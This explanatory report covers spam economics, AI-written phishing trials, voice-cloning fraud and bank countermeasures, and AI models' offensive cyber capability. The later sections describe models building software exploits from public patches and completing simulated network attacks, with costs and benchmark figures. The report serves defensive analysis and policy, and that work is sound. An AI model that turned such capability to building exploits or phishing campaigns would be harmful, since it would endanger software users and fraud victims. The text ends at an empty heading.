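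Spam made up about 60% of email at the time, according to figures Datamation took from the filtering company Brightmail. The share then rose, and Microsoft later put it at 97%, as Cluley noted in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*.

Gates's puzzles had an obvious weakness once spammers had botnets, because they could use the hijacked computers to solve them. A fee on email would have required nearly every mail provider in the world to take part. He was right about authentication but some 20 years early. The spokesman's weaker promise also came closer to the truth than one might infer from the 97% figure, which is based on messages sent rather than messages that reached inboxes. Google now claims to keep more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software out of Gmail inboxes. Spam did become manageable for people with accounts at large providers, even though spammers were sending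 far more of it than in 2004.

### What a million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet to find out how often spam succeeds. Its operators sent orders to the hijacked machines through intermediary computers. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the orders, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the spammers' website. They sent no additional spam to the public. In the spring of 2008 they tracked 469 million messages, most of them from a 26-day campaign advertising an online pharmacy.

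| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

Storm's operators needed more than 12 million messages for each attempted purchase. Mail servers refused or failed to receive about three quarters of the messages, and filters caught most of the others. The researchers also had Storm send spam to their own test accounts. For every 100,000 messages, about 7 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail, while 131 got past the commercial filter at the researchers' department. The researchers warn against ranking the services by these results, because they come from one botnet over a short period.

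The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Spammers who hired a botnet reportedly paid nearly $80 per million, ten times as much. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so did not pay that price. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet's activity. If the rest performed equally well, the campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. At the second rate it would earn about $3.5 million a year, though the researchers call that extrapolation "dangerous" because the sample is small.

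In the earlier formula for expected harm, N × p × L, filters had helped push p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, below one in ten million. Spammers made up for it by raising N, the number of attempts, and Kanich and colleagues say that better content filters forced them to. Because each extra message cost almost nothing, even a minute success rate could support a business, but the margin was thin. If the spammer had needed to pay a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, the charge would have wiped out the pharmacy's revenue.

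The success rate also depended heavily on what the message asked people to do. Storm's operators ran two other campaigns to infect more computers, one disguised as an electronic postcard and the other as an April Fool's joke. One recipient in 265,000 ran the program in the first and one in 178,000 in the second, about 50 to 70 times the rate at which people tried to buy pills. So we can't use the pharmacy figures to judge how well filters protect against fraud or malicious software, and Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against doing so.

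### Cutting off the senders

If spammers can make up for better filters by sending more messages, defenders might do better to take away their equipment. The best test of this idea came on 11 November 2008, when McColo, a Californian firm that rented out servers, lost its internet connection. Its two internet providers disconnected it after the *Washington Post* showed them what it had found there. McColo's customers included the controllers of several major botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The hijacked computers still worked, but the controllers could no longer send them orders.

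Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, reported that volume fell by 70% after McColo was shut down. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed a sharp drop using seven weeks of mail records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the shutdown, the provider had rejected as many as 900,000 messages because they were addressed to accounts that didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day for that reason. Rejections based on blocklists also fell by proportionately more than spam as a whole. McColo's customers had apparently been sending much of the spam that was easiest to catch, so a mail system that relied on blocklists alone gained less than the 70% figure suggests.

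*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found some reduction in spam from 87% of the regions that sent it. But by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, spam was back at its earlier volume, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009). The Google report suggests that spammers were building sturdier botnets and holding back some of their capacity to avoid exposing another host.

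Later shutdowns achieved less. When another provider, 3FN, went offline in 2009, spam recovered in under a month. After a third, Real Host, was shut down, it recovered in two days. Security groups then targeted the botnets directly and crippled one called Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers. But Google found that spam in early 2010 was 6% higher than a year earlier, and concluded that spammers who lost a botnet bought, rented or built another. McColo's shutdown had mattered more because so many operators depended on that one company, and they avoided such dependence afterward.

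### Cutting off the money

Spammers who sold goods also had to get paid. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything such a business needed, from botnets to shipping. They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, identified the sellers behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for pills, herbal products, counterfeit watches and pirated software. For each stage of the business, they then asked how much of it would stop if defenders removed a supplier, and how quickly the sellers could find a replacement.

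Bank accounts were a more promising target than web addresses or servers because they were much harder to replace. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but a new name cost under a dollar in bulk. Hijacked computers could replace servers, and criminals sold access to a thousand of them in Asia for $5 to $10. Customers paid by credit card, so each seller needed a bank willing to accept the card payments, and three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Opening an account with a new bank took days or weeks, and the old bank could keep some of the seller's money.

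The card companies soon acted on this weakness. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases to identify the banks involved, then complaining to the card networks. The manager of one sales program, quoted in Krebs on Security (2012), said that Visa began fining merchants $25,000 for every domain offering certain branded medicines, and that some banks refused further business.

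In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of complaints by placing orders with 40 sales programs over two years. Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. When nobody had complained, 36% of their next orders with the same program went through the same bank and 18% failed. After a complaint, 11% went through the same bank, 69% went through a different one and 21% failed. Being forced to change banks could cost a program more than $1 million that the old bank held back.

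The results differed between software and pharmaceuticals. Software companies pursued every counterfeit seller and each new account it opened, and most of these sellers closed. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," one participant wrote on a Russian forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. The pharmacies faced less systematic pressure and had more money at stake, so they found ways to continue. Some replaced brand names with generic ones, which gave brand owners weaker grounds for complaint. Others disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics in the payment records. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments were coded correctly, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% were coded falsely. Several programs demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One affiliate said only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

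Filters made spam less effective, and pressure on payments made it less profitable. Payment pressure counts as avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme because it weakens the motive to attack. It worked better than the shutdowns because spammers could not easily replace a bank, and because Visa and Mastercard could impose rules on banks worldwide. The evidence that it worked is strongest for counterfeit software, where brand owners kept up the pressure.

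### What AI has changed so far

Language models also removed the work of writing a good message. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had anticipated this in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which considered AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. At the time, phishers could either send one crude message to millions of people or spend hours researching a single victim to write a convincing one. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease this trade-off, so that more people could carry out such attacks, faster and against more targets. They described what was likely if adequate defenses did not appear, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain in the end.

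Experiments with human subjects support the half of this forecast that concerns what AI can do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an AI system that searched for public information about each of 101 participants and wrote a personal message. About 54% of the recipients clicked on the link, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing messages. When a human checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%. In an earlier trial by Heiding and others, with 112 participants, 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on messages from GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for messages designed by hand according to a set of psychological rules. In a 2025 trial with 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked on messages written by commercial chatbots. These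 experiments are small and count clicks, which are several steps away from a stolen password or payment.

The other half concerns what criminals do, which changed later than the five-year horizon. The security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago trained a detector on messages from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam that Barracuda caught in April 2025, but only 14% of the attempts at *business email compromise*, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. Detectors of AI text make mistakes, and the sample contains only messages that Barracuda recognised as malicious. Still, AI spread first through bulk spam, where targeting matters least, and more slowly through the personal fraud that worried Brundage and colleagues most.

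The AI-written messages had better grammar and a more formal tone than the others, but were no more urgent. Readers can no longer rely on clumsy English as a warning. Defenses that check the sender's domain, its reputation or where a link leads are less affected, because they don't depend on how well the message is written.

Reported losses don't yet show a surge that coincides with AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the following figures for business email compromise, except for the averages, which are calculated from them.

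| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1.30 billion | $64,000 |
| 2022 | 21,832 | $2.74 billion | $126,000 |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |

Losses from this kind of fraud doubled between 2018 and 2022, before most criminals had access to a capable language model, and then changed little through 2024. The number of complaints was nearly flat throughout, so the growth came from larger losses per case. Defenses may have kept pace with AI, or writing may never have been what limited the fraud, since a criminal also needs to know who pays whom and needs a bank account to collect the money. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and they include only losses that victims reported.

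The same center recorded 193,407 complaints of ordinary phishing and spoofing in 2024 but only $70 million in losses, about $360 per complaint. These loss figures are probably too low, since a theft that begins with a phishing message can be recorded as another crime.

### Where the precedent applies to AI

The history of spam should be a fair guide to other attacks that depend on huge numbers of cheap attempts, such as bulk scam messages and automated account sign-ups. Defenders can learn from each attempt. Google's filtering service for businesses handled more than 3 billion connections a day in 2010, so its engineers could see a new trick many times within hours. Attackers learn quickly too, since a spammer can open a free account and check which messages get through. But when a few large providers handle most of the mail, one improvement protects many people at once. In 2008, Gmail, Yahoo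 and Hotmail accounted for only about 16.5% of the addresses on the Storm botnet's lists, and the rest depended on whatever defenses thousands of separate mail servers had.

The precedent is much weaker for targeted fraud. A fraudster who has broken into a supplier's account can send one message, with no link, asking a customer to pay the next invoice to a new bank account. The message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, comes from a sender with a good reputation, and doesn't resemble known spam. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned about $8 per million messages, whereas a targeted fraud that succeeded only once in a million attempts would take $129,000, the average loss in the FBI's figures. If AI made each tailored attempt cheap enough, this kind of fraud could be very profitable even at a success rate that would nearly bankrupt a pharmacy spammer.

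The useful defenses against such fraud are again mostly outside the filter. A company can require its staff to confirm new bank details by calling a number they already have, or to get a second person's approval. This fraud is harder to fight through the payment system than pill selling was. A cardholder can contest a charge months later, and the seller's bank is liable if the seller has vanished, so that bank has a reason to be careful about which sellers it accepts. But a company that has sent a bank transfer to a criminal often can't get the money back.

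Spam is a poor guide to rare, catastrophic attacks. Filters improved because recipients received bad messages, reported them and lost little. Nobody can train a defense against engineered pathogens this way, because there are not thousands of past releases to learn from. The payment bottleneck would not help much either, because it worked against people who wanted money, and someone who wants to cause mass death doesn't need to collect card payments.

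## How have banks and other institutions responded to cheap voice cloning?

Email filters do little against a fraudster who picks one victim and phones them. People and banks have long treated a familiar voice on the phone as evidence of who is speaking. Voice cloning software, which imitates a particular person's speech, now makes that evidence cheap to forge. A criminal can play the cloned voice to an automated bank login or to someone who knows the real speaker. Banks can replace voice logins, but people will still recognise the voice of a boss or grandchild.

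### How a voice login works

A customer enrols by repeating a phrase over the phone. Software reduces the recording to a list of numbers, the *voiceprint*, which captures features such as accent, pace and the resonance of the throat and mouth. When somebody later calls, the software makes a second list from the new recording and compares the two:

accept the caller if similarity(stored voiceprint, new recording) ≥ t

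The bank chooses the threshold, t. A high threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine customers who have a cold or a bad line.

Voice verification systems are trained to tell one person from another, and they work well against a thief who speaks in his own voice. But a cloning program is designed to reproduce the features these systems compare, so a good clone can score almost as high as the customer. Raising t, the score needed to pass, then shuts out customers along with clones. Customers also can't change a copied voice as they would a stolen password.

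### When cloning became cheap

In 2017 the Canadian start-up Lyrebird said it could copy a voice from one minute of audio, though the results sounded artificial. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described a system, VALL-E, that needed three seconds of audio. They kept it private, but ElevenLabs opened a public cloning service at about the same time. By March 2023 anyone could clone a voice with "a short sample and a few bucks", according to IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security* (2023). The sample lengths are the developers' own claims, and a convincing copy may take more audio.

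In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to access his balance and recent transactions at Lloyds Bank in the UK. Motherboard's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how he uploaded about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs for free and played the result to the bank's automated phone line. The system rejected the clone several times, then accepted it after he made adjustments. He also had to give his date of birth, which criminals can often find in stolen data.

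Lloyds told Motherboard that it knew about synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen a criminal use one against its customers. It said voice login had sharply reduced phone-banking fraud and was safer than asking customers security questions. In March 2024 OpenAI announced a system that cloned a voice from 15 seconds of audio, withheld it from general release, and urged institutions to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts. Eight months later a BBC reporter was still able to use a clone of her own voice to pass the voice checks at Santander and at Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds.

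### Confirmed frauds and vendors' claims

The best-documented fraud took place in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm. An employee in the finance department received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious but put his doubts aside. A video call with the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, had persuaded him. Police said the criminals had used public YouTube video and audio of the people they impersonated, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

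The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $26 million) to five local accounts. Dezeen reported that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. The police had not seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme before, according to the South China Morning Post.

Few other cases are as clearly the result of voice cloning. In 2019 the insurer Euler Hermes said that criminals had used a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company, but the public evidence was mainly a manager's memory of his boss's accent and intonation. Victims can rarely tell a clone from a good mimic, and investigators often have no recording to examine. Surveys have the same problem. In 2023 the security company McAfee reported that a tenth of 7,000 adults had been targets of an AI voice scam.

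Companies that sell fraud detection also benefit from concern about the threat. BioCatch, one such company, reported a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025, but that figure includes scams of every kind. A commentator in IT Brief UK interpreted that year's British fraud figures as a sign that AI-generated fraud was becoming the fastest-growing risk.

The figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. UK Finance sorts cases by the story the criminal told rather than by the technology used.

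| Losses in the UK | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief gets into an account by phone banking | £15.5m | £17.6m | £7.9m |
| Criminal poses as the victim's bank or the police | £137.3m | £78.9m | £55.5m |
| Criminal poses as another organisation | £77.5m | £57.3m | £36.9m |
| Criminal poses as the victim's chief executive | £12.7m | £11.6m | £5.6m |
| Criminal redirects payment of a real bill | £56.7m | £50.3m | £41.3m |
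| Fake investment | £171.7m | £107.8m | £221.5m |

Phone-banking losses rose by a fifth in 2023, the year voice cloning became cheap, but by 2025 they were the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall to voice recognition software and the declining use of phone banking. Reporters have beaten the voice check, but it still stops thieves who work from lists of stolen account details, because they usually have no recordings of the customers.

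Voice cloning should be most useful in scams where a criminal poses as someone the victim means to pay or obey. In Britain, losses to the four kinds of scam that fit this description fell from £284 million in 2021 to £139 million in 2025, while cloning became cheap. Losses might have fallen further without cloning, so the figures don't rule out harm, but they are evidence against claims of a surge in British voice fraud. Criminals there have had more success with fake investments, which they often advertise on social media and which don't require them to sound like a particular person.

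Annual totals can understate the risk of rare, large frauds. One theft as large as the one from Arup, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled the 2025 total for losses to criminals posing as chief executives.

### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The most direct response is to stop accepting a voice as sufficient proof of identity. Since 2017, guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have allowed any biometric only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone or a security key. NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) keep that rule. A voice plus a date of birth would fail it because neither is an object the customer holds. The guidelines bind US federal agencies, but private banks can choose whether to follow them.

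A *device-bound credential* can meet the rule. The customer's phone creates a secret key and stores it in a protected chip. At each login, the bank sends a random number, the phone signs it with the key, and the bank verifies the signature. A cloned voice can't produce the signature, and the customer can't read the key out to a caller. By contrast, UK Finance reports that criminals routinely trick people into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send by text. Even so, passcodes and similar checks helped reduce the average loss per case of card fraud from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

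Thieves can still steal the phone, and BioCatch says that fraud using stolen devices more than doubled in 2025. The procedure for customers who lose their phones is another weak point. If a call centre will register a new device for anyone who sounds like the customer, a criminal can use a cloned voice to register their own.

Login checks don't help when the real customer is tricked into making the payment, as at Arup. The usual advice is to hang up and call back on a number obtained beforehand. Arup's employee did seek some confirmation, but on a video call the criminals had arranged. The deception ended when he contacted headquarters independently, and doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

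Institutions can also verify a caller by asking a question that only the real person can answer. In 2024, according to Bloomberg, a Ferrari executive asked a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive which book he had just recommended, and the caller hung up. Both methods work equally well against a poor clone and a perfect one, but the evidence for them consists mostly of cases like these, in which somebody happened to check.

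With *payee-name checks*, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank before a transfer whether the name the payer typed matches the account holder, and warns the payer if it doesn't. Britain's largest banks introduced the check in 2020, and it soon covered about 90% of domestic transfers. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer it free. A bank that fails to do the check properly must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result, but a customer who ignores a warning generally bears the loss.

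Name checks should work best against criminals who redirect a real payment, because the criminal's account is rarely in the supplier's name. British losses to redirected bills fell from £68.8 million in 2020 to £41.3 million in 2025, and the number of cases halved. UK Finance thinks that name checks and payment warnings help catch this kind of fraud, but banks introduced several measures over the same years, so the fall can't be attributed to name checks alone. Name checks do little against a fake investment firm that holds an account in its own name.

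Since October 2024, British law has also let banks delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Some banks have trained specialist staff to phone the customer during the delay and talk through the payment, which they call "breaking the spell". The delay has to come before the money leaves because little of it is recovered afterwards. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that banks recovered only 16% of the value of the scam payments they had to refund. But delays also inconvenience customers whose payments are genuine.

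### Detecting synthetic speech

Banks that keep voice logins can add a second program that judges whether the speech came from a person or a machine. Developers train this detector on recordings of both, and it learns the traces that particular generators leave, such as unnatural transitions between sounds. It can be very accurate on new samples from the same generators, but a criminal can use a generator that was missing from the training recordings.

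*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller et al., 2022) tested a range of published detectors on 38 hours of genuine and fake recordings of politicians and celebrities collected from the internet. Error rates were up to 1,000% higher than on the standard laboratory test. Open-source audio detectors also did far worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a later test set that used fakes circulated during 2024, than on older benchmarks. Detection is even harder over the phone because phone lines strip out part of the sound.

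Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose a bank receives a million calls a year, of which 100 use a clone, and its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real customers. It will flag 95 clones and about 10,000 customers, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. The bank can ask flagged callers for further proof, but it can't refuse them all.

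Each new generator may also require retraining the detector, whereas a better clone gains nothing against a device-bound credential.

### Authenticating the phone number

Criminals can also forge the number that appears on the recipient's screen. To counter this, the United States uses a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, under which the caller's phone company digitally signs each call to vouch for the number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large carriers to adopt the standards on their internet-based networks by mid-2021. Older networks can't carry the signature, and a criminal can still make a properly signed call from his own number.

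In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers who use them now generally need the recipient's consent. The ruling came weeks after a robocall imitating President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. The commission later fined the consultant behind the robocall $6 million. The ruling gives regulators a clear case against people who make such calls in bulk and can be traced, but it does little to deter a fraudster abroad who is already committing a more serious crime.

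### Refund rules and the incentive to adapt

Most of these defenses cost money, and a bank has less reason to pay for them if its customers bear the losses. Britain has shifted more of the losses to banks and payment firms for *authorised push payment* scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. A voluntary refund code already covered most large banks. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, compared with 17% at other firms. Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required every bank and payment firm to refund eligible victims, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

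The bank that receives the stolen money must now pay half of each refund. Previously it usually paid nothing, even if it had let criminals open the accounts. Suppose criminals collect £10 million a year through accounts at one bank, and better screening would halve the thefts at a cost of £2 million. Under the old arrangement, the bank would have spent £2 million to save other people £5 million. Now it would also save itself up to £2.5 million in refunds, which is more than the screening costs.

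Banks responded roughly as this reasoning predicts. One firm outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that its new liability prompted a review led by the chief executive. It said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. The firm added fraud-detection models, held risky payments and monitored incoming money. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had already been refunding victims mostly reported smaller changes, except in their checks on receiving accounts, where the liability was also new.

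The evaluation, which the regulator commissioned, found that scam losses on the UK's main instant payment system were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the year after the rule took effect than in April to December 2023, after seasonal adjustment. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116. The rule applied to all firms at once, so the evaluators had no control group. They inferred its effect partly from larger improvements at the firms with the most fraud. The rule's incentive could explain that pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures also tend to improve by chance.

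The banks dispute that the rule is stopping fraud. UK Finance (2026) reports that authorised payment losses rose by 19% in 2025 by its count, and objects that only banks must refund victims, although most scams start online or by phone. The two counts differ mainly because Frontier Economics dates a scam to when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it to when the claim was closed. Victims of fake investments can take 18 months to report them, so many of the investment losses that UK Finance recorded in 2025 probably came from scams that began before the rule.

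Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total was £355 million in 2025, almost the same as £352 million in 2023. But scam payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £44 million over those two years. Losses on covered payments therefore probably fell, while some criminals switched to payments that no bank has to refund. Frontier Economics estimates the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole increase in payments abroad, the benefit would be close to zero, even after allowing for scams that victims haven't reported yet.

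The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sees no sign that guaranteed refunds are making people significantly less cautious, as some critics had feared they would. It reports that in the first 18 months, firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a December 2026 consultation on changes to the rules.

None of these results separates voice cloning from other scams, because the rule applies whether the criminal used a clone, a text message or his own voice. A bank therefore has a reason to stop the payment even if it hasn't proved that a voice was fake.

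### Did institutions act in time?

The most useful defenses mostly predate cheap voice cloning. NIST's rule on biometrics dates from 2017, the British refund code from 2019 and payee-name checks from 2020. Their designers were dealing with stolen passwords and ordinary impersonation, and the measures also happened to work against cloned voices.

Measures aimed specifically at voice cloning came later. Lyrebird's demonstration gave banks more than five years' warning before the public could clone a voice for a few dollars, yet someone used a free clone to get into a Lloyds account in 2023, and another clone passed the check at Halifax in 2024. The FCC's ruling on artificial voices came about a year after cloning became cheap. This delay seems to have done British bank customers little harm, because few criminals attacked voice logins when ordinary deception was easier. The delay would have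 mattered more if attacking voice logins had been profitable on a large scale from the start.

### Why relatives have less protection

In a family emergency scam, the caller claims to be a grandchild or other relative who has been arrested or hurt and needs money at once. The scam is much older than AI. In 2022, before cheap cloning, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received over 5,100 reports of phone scammers posing as friends or family, with losses of about $11 million. A cloned voice makes the story more convincing, and a few seconds of video from social media may be enough to make one.

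Banks can require a registered phone, and companies can require two people to approve a payment. A grandmother who gets a scam call has only the sound of the voice to go on and a minute or two to decide, often while the caller begs her not to tell anyone. Banks also see thousands of attempts and can learn from them, while she may get one such call in her life.

The law also treats the two victims differently. Federal law generally makes an American bank refund a customer if a criminal empties her account by playing a cloned voice to the bank's phone line. If the clone instead tricks her into sending the money herself, the bank usually owes her nothing, so it has less reason to intervene. In Britain she would probably get a refund for a domestic bank transfer, but the rule doesn't cover card payments, international transfers, cryptocurrency or cash handed to a courier. The Payment Systems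 Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* describes a survey in which 71% of victims were unaware of the refund rule and 49% had not tried to get their money back.

The FTC has banned impersonation of businesses and government agencies since April 2024, and that year it proposed extending the ban to impersonation of individuals. It mainly advises families to hang up and call the relative on a known number. The FBI also suggests agreeing on a secret word in advance. Both methods are free and would work even against a perfect clone, but a frightened person has to remember them while the caller keeps talking.

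Bank staff sometimes provide a second opinion to a relative who lacks one. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch employees call the police when they suspect that a customer is withdrawing or sending money to a criminal. UK Finance reports that they made 12,034 such calls in 2025 and stopped £58.8 million from reaching criminals. The scheme helps people who go to a branch, but those who pay through a banking app have to rely on the bank's software to flag an unusual payment.

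## Were software flaws fixed before hacking capability spread to open models?

Programmers can fix a software flaw for good, and 2026 provided a rough test of whether they can do so before attackers get an AI model able to exploit it. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first AI model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview on one test of this ability. Defenders had a head start of about four months. They found thousands of flaws, but serious ones in widely used software were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out.

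### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Someone who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. The maintainers check that the flaw is real, write a fix and agree on a date to announce it. Everyone keeps the details secret until then, which is called an *embargo*. Companies that distribute the program often receive the fix early to prepare their own versions. On the agreed day, the maintainers publish the fix, or *patch*, with an advisory that gives the flaw an identifying number and a severity score out of 10. Each copy of the program stays vulnerable until someone installs the patch on it.

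AI has most visibly sped up the finding of flaws, but the later steps still depend on people. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer who scanned software written in the programming language PHP describes sending the results to maintainers, who then had to sort the security flaws from the ordinary bugs and false alarms. Many maintainers are volunteers, and the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) suggests that they tell anyone who reports a flaw that they work in their spare time, and perhaps ask for two weeks to make a first assessment. Finders have traditionally kept a flaw secret for up to 90 days, but Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* argues that AI has made that period pointless, because others may find the same flaw sooner.

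Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because it shows them which part of the program was faulty. Users who haven't installed it are then in more danger than before. The *patch gap* is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they develop their code in public, so a fix can appear in the code days before the release that contains it.

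*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six versions of the Firefox browser, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six. Each attack let the researchers read files on the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours, but the researchers had spent over $100,000 in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome without a successful attack, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

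Firefox now releases an update every week. If a fix appears in the public code just after one release, users may wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to write an exploit would have five days to use it, and one who needs 12 hours would have six and a half. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it, without anyone having to write fixes faster.

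### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

Shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag between open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it considered most likely to be leading at the time, with older closed models.

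The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in programs or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight would normally need a security expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

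The second test measured whether a model could carry out a long attack without help. AISI built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber skills. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag comes from these two tests. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

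The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the price of the same capability fell by a factor of about 45 in five months. A full-length run on the simulated network cost $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, and running a model on other hardware might cost more or less.

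AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it had fewer simulations. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they were easier to attack than a well-run company. But AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The study also couldn't establish how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance than earlier models had been. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of the 32-step simulated attack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quotes a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, who said in July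 that "nothing open-weight" was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. The article adds that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

GLM-5.3 arrived weeks later. On a test of exploiting flaws in part of Chrome, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, ran that comparison. But Anthropic's account of its tests, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), cites an American government assessment that also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber skills.

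Other measurements imply a longer lag than four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several cyber benchmarks and estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an earlier study by the firm Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and put open models 5.7 months behind. Open models can evidently catch up on one skill sooner than on the whole range, and the skill that matters most to defenders is whichever one attackers have lacked.

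### What defenders did with the head start

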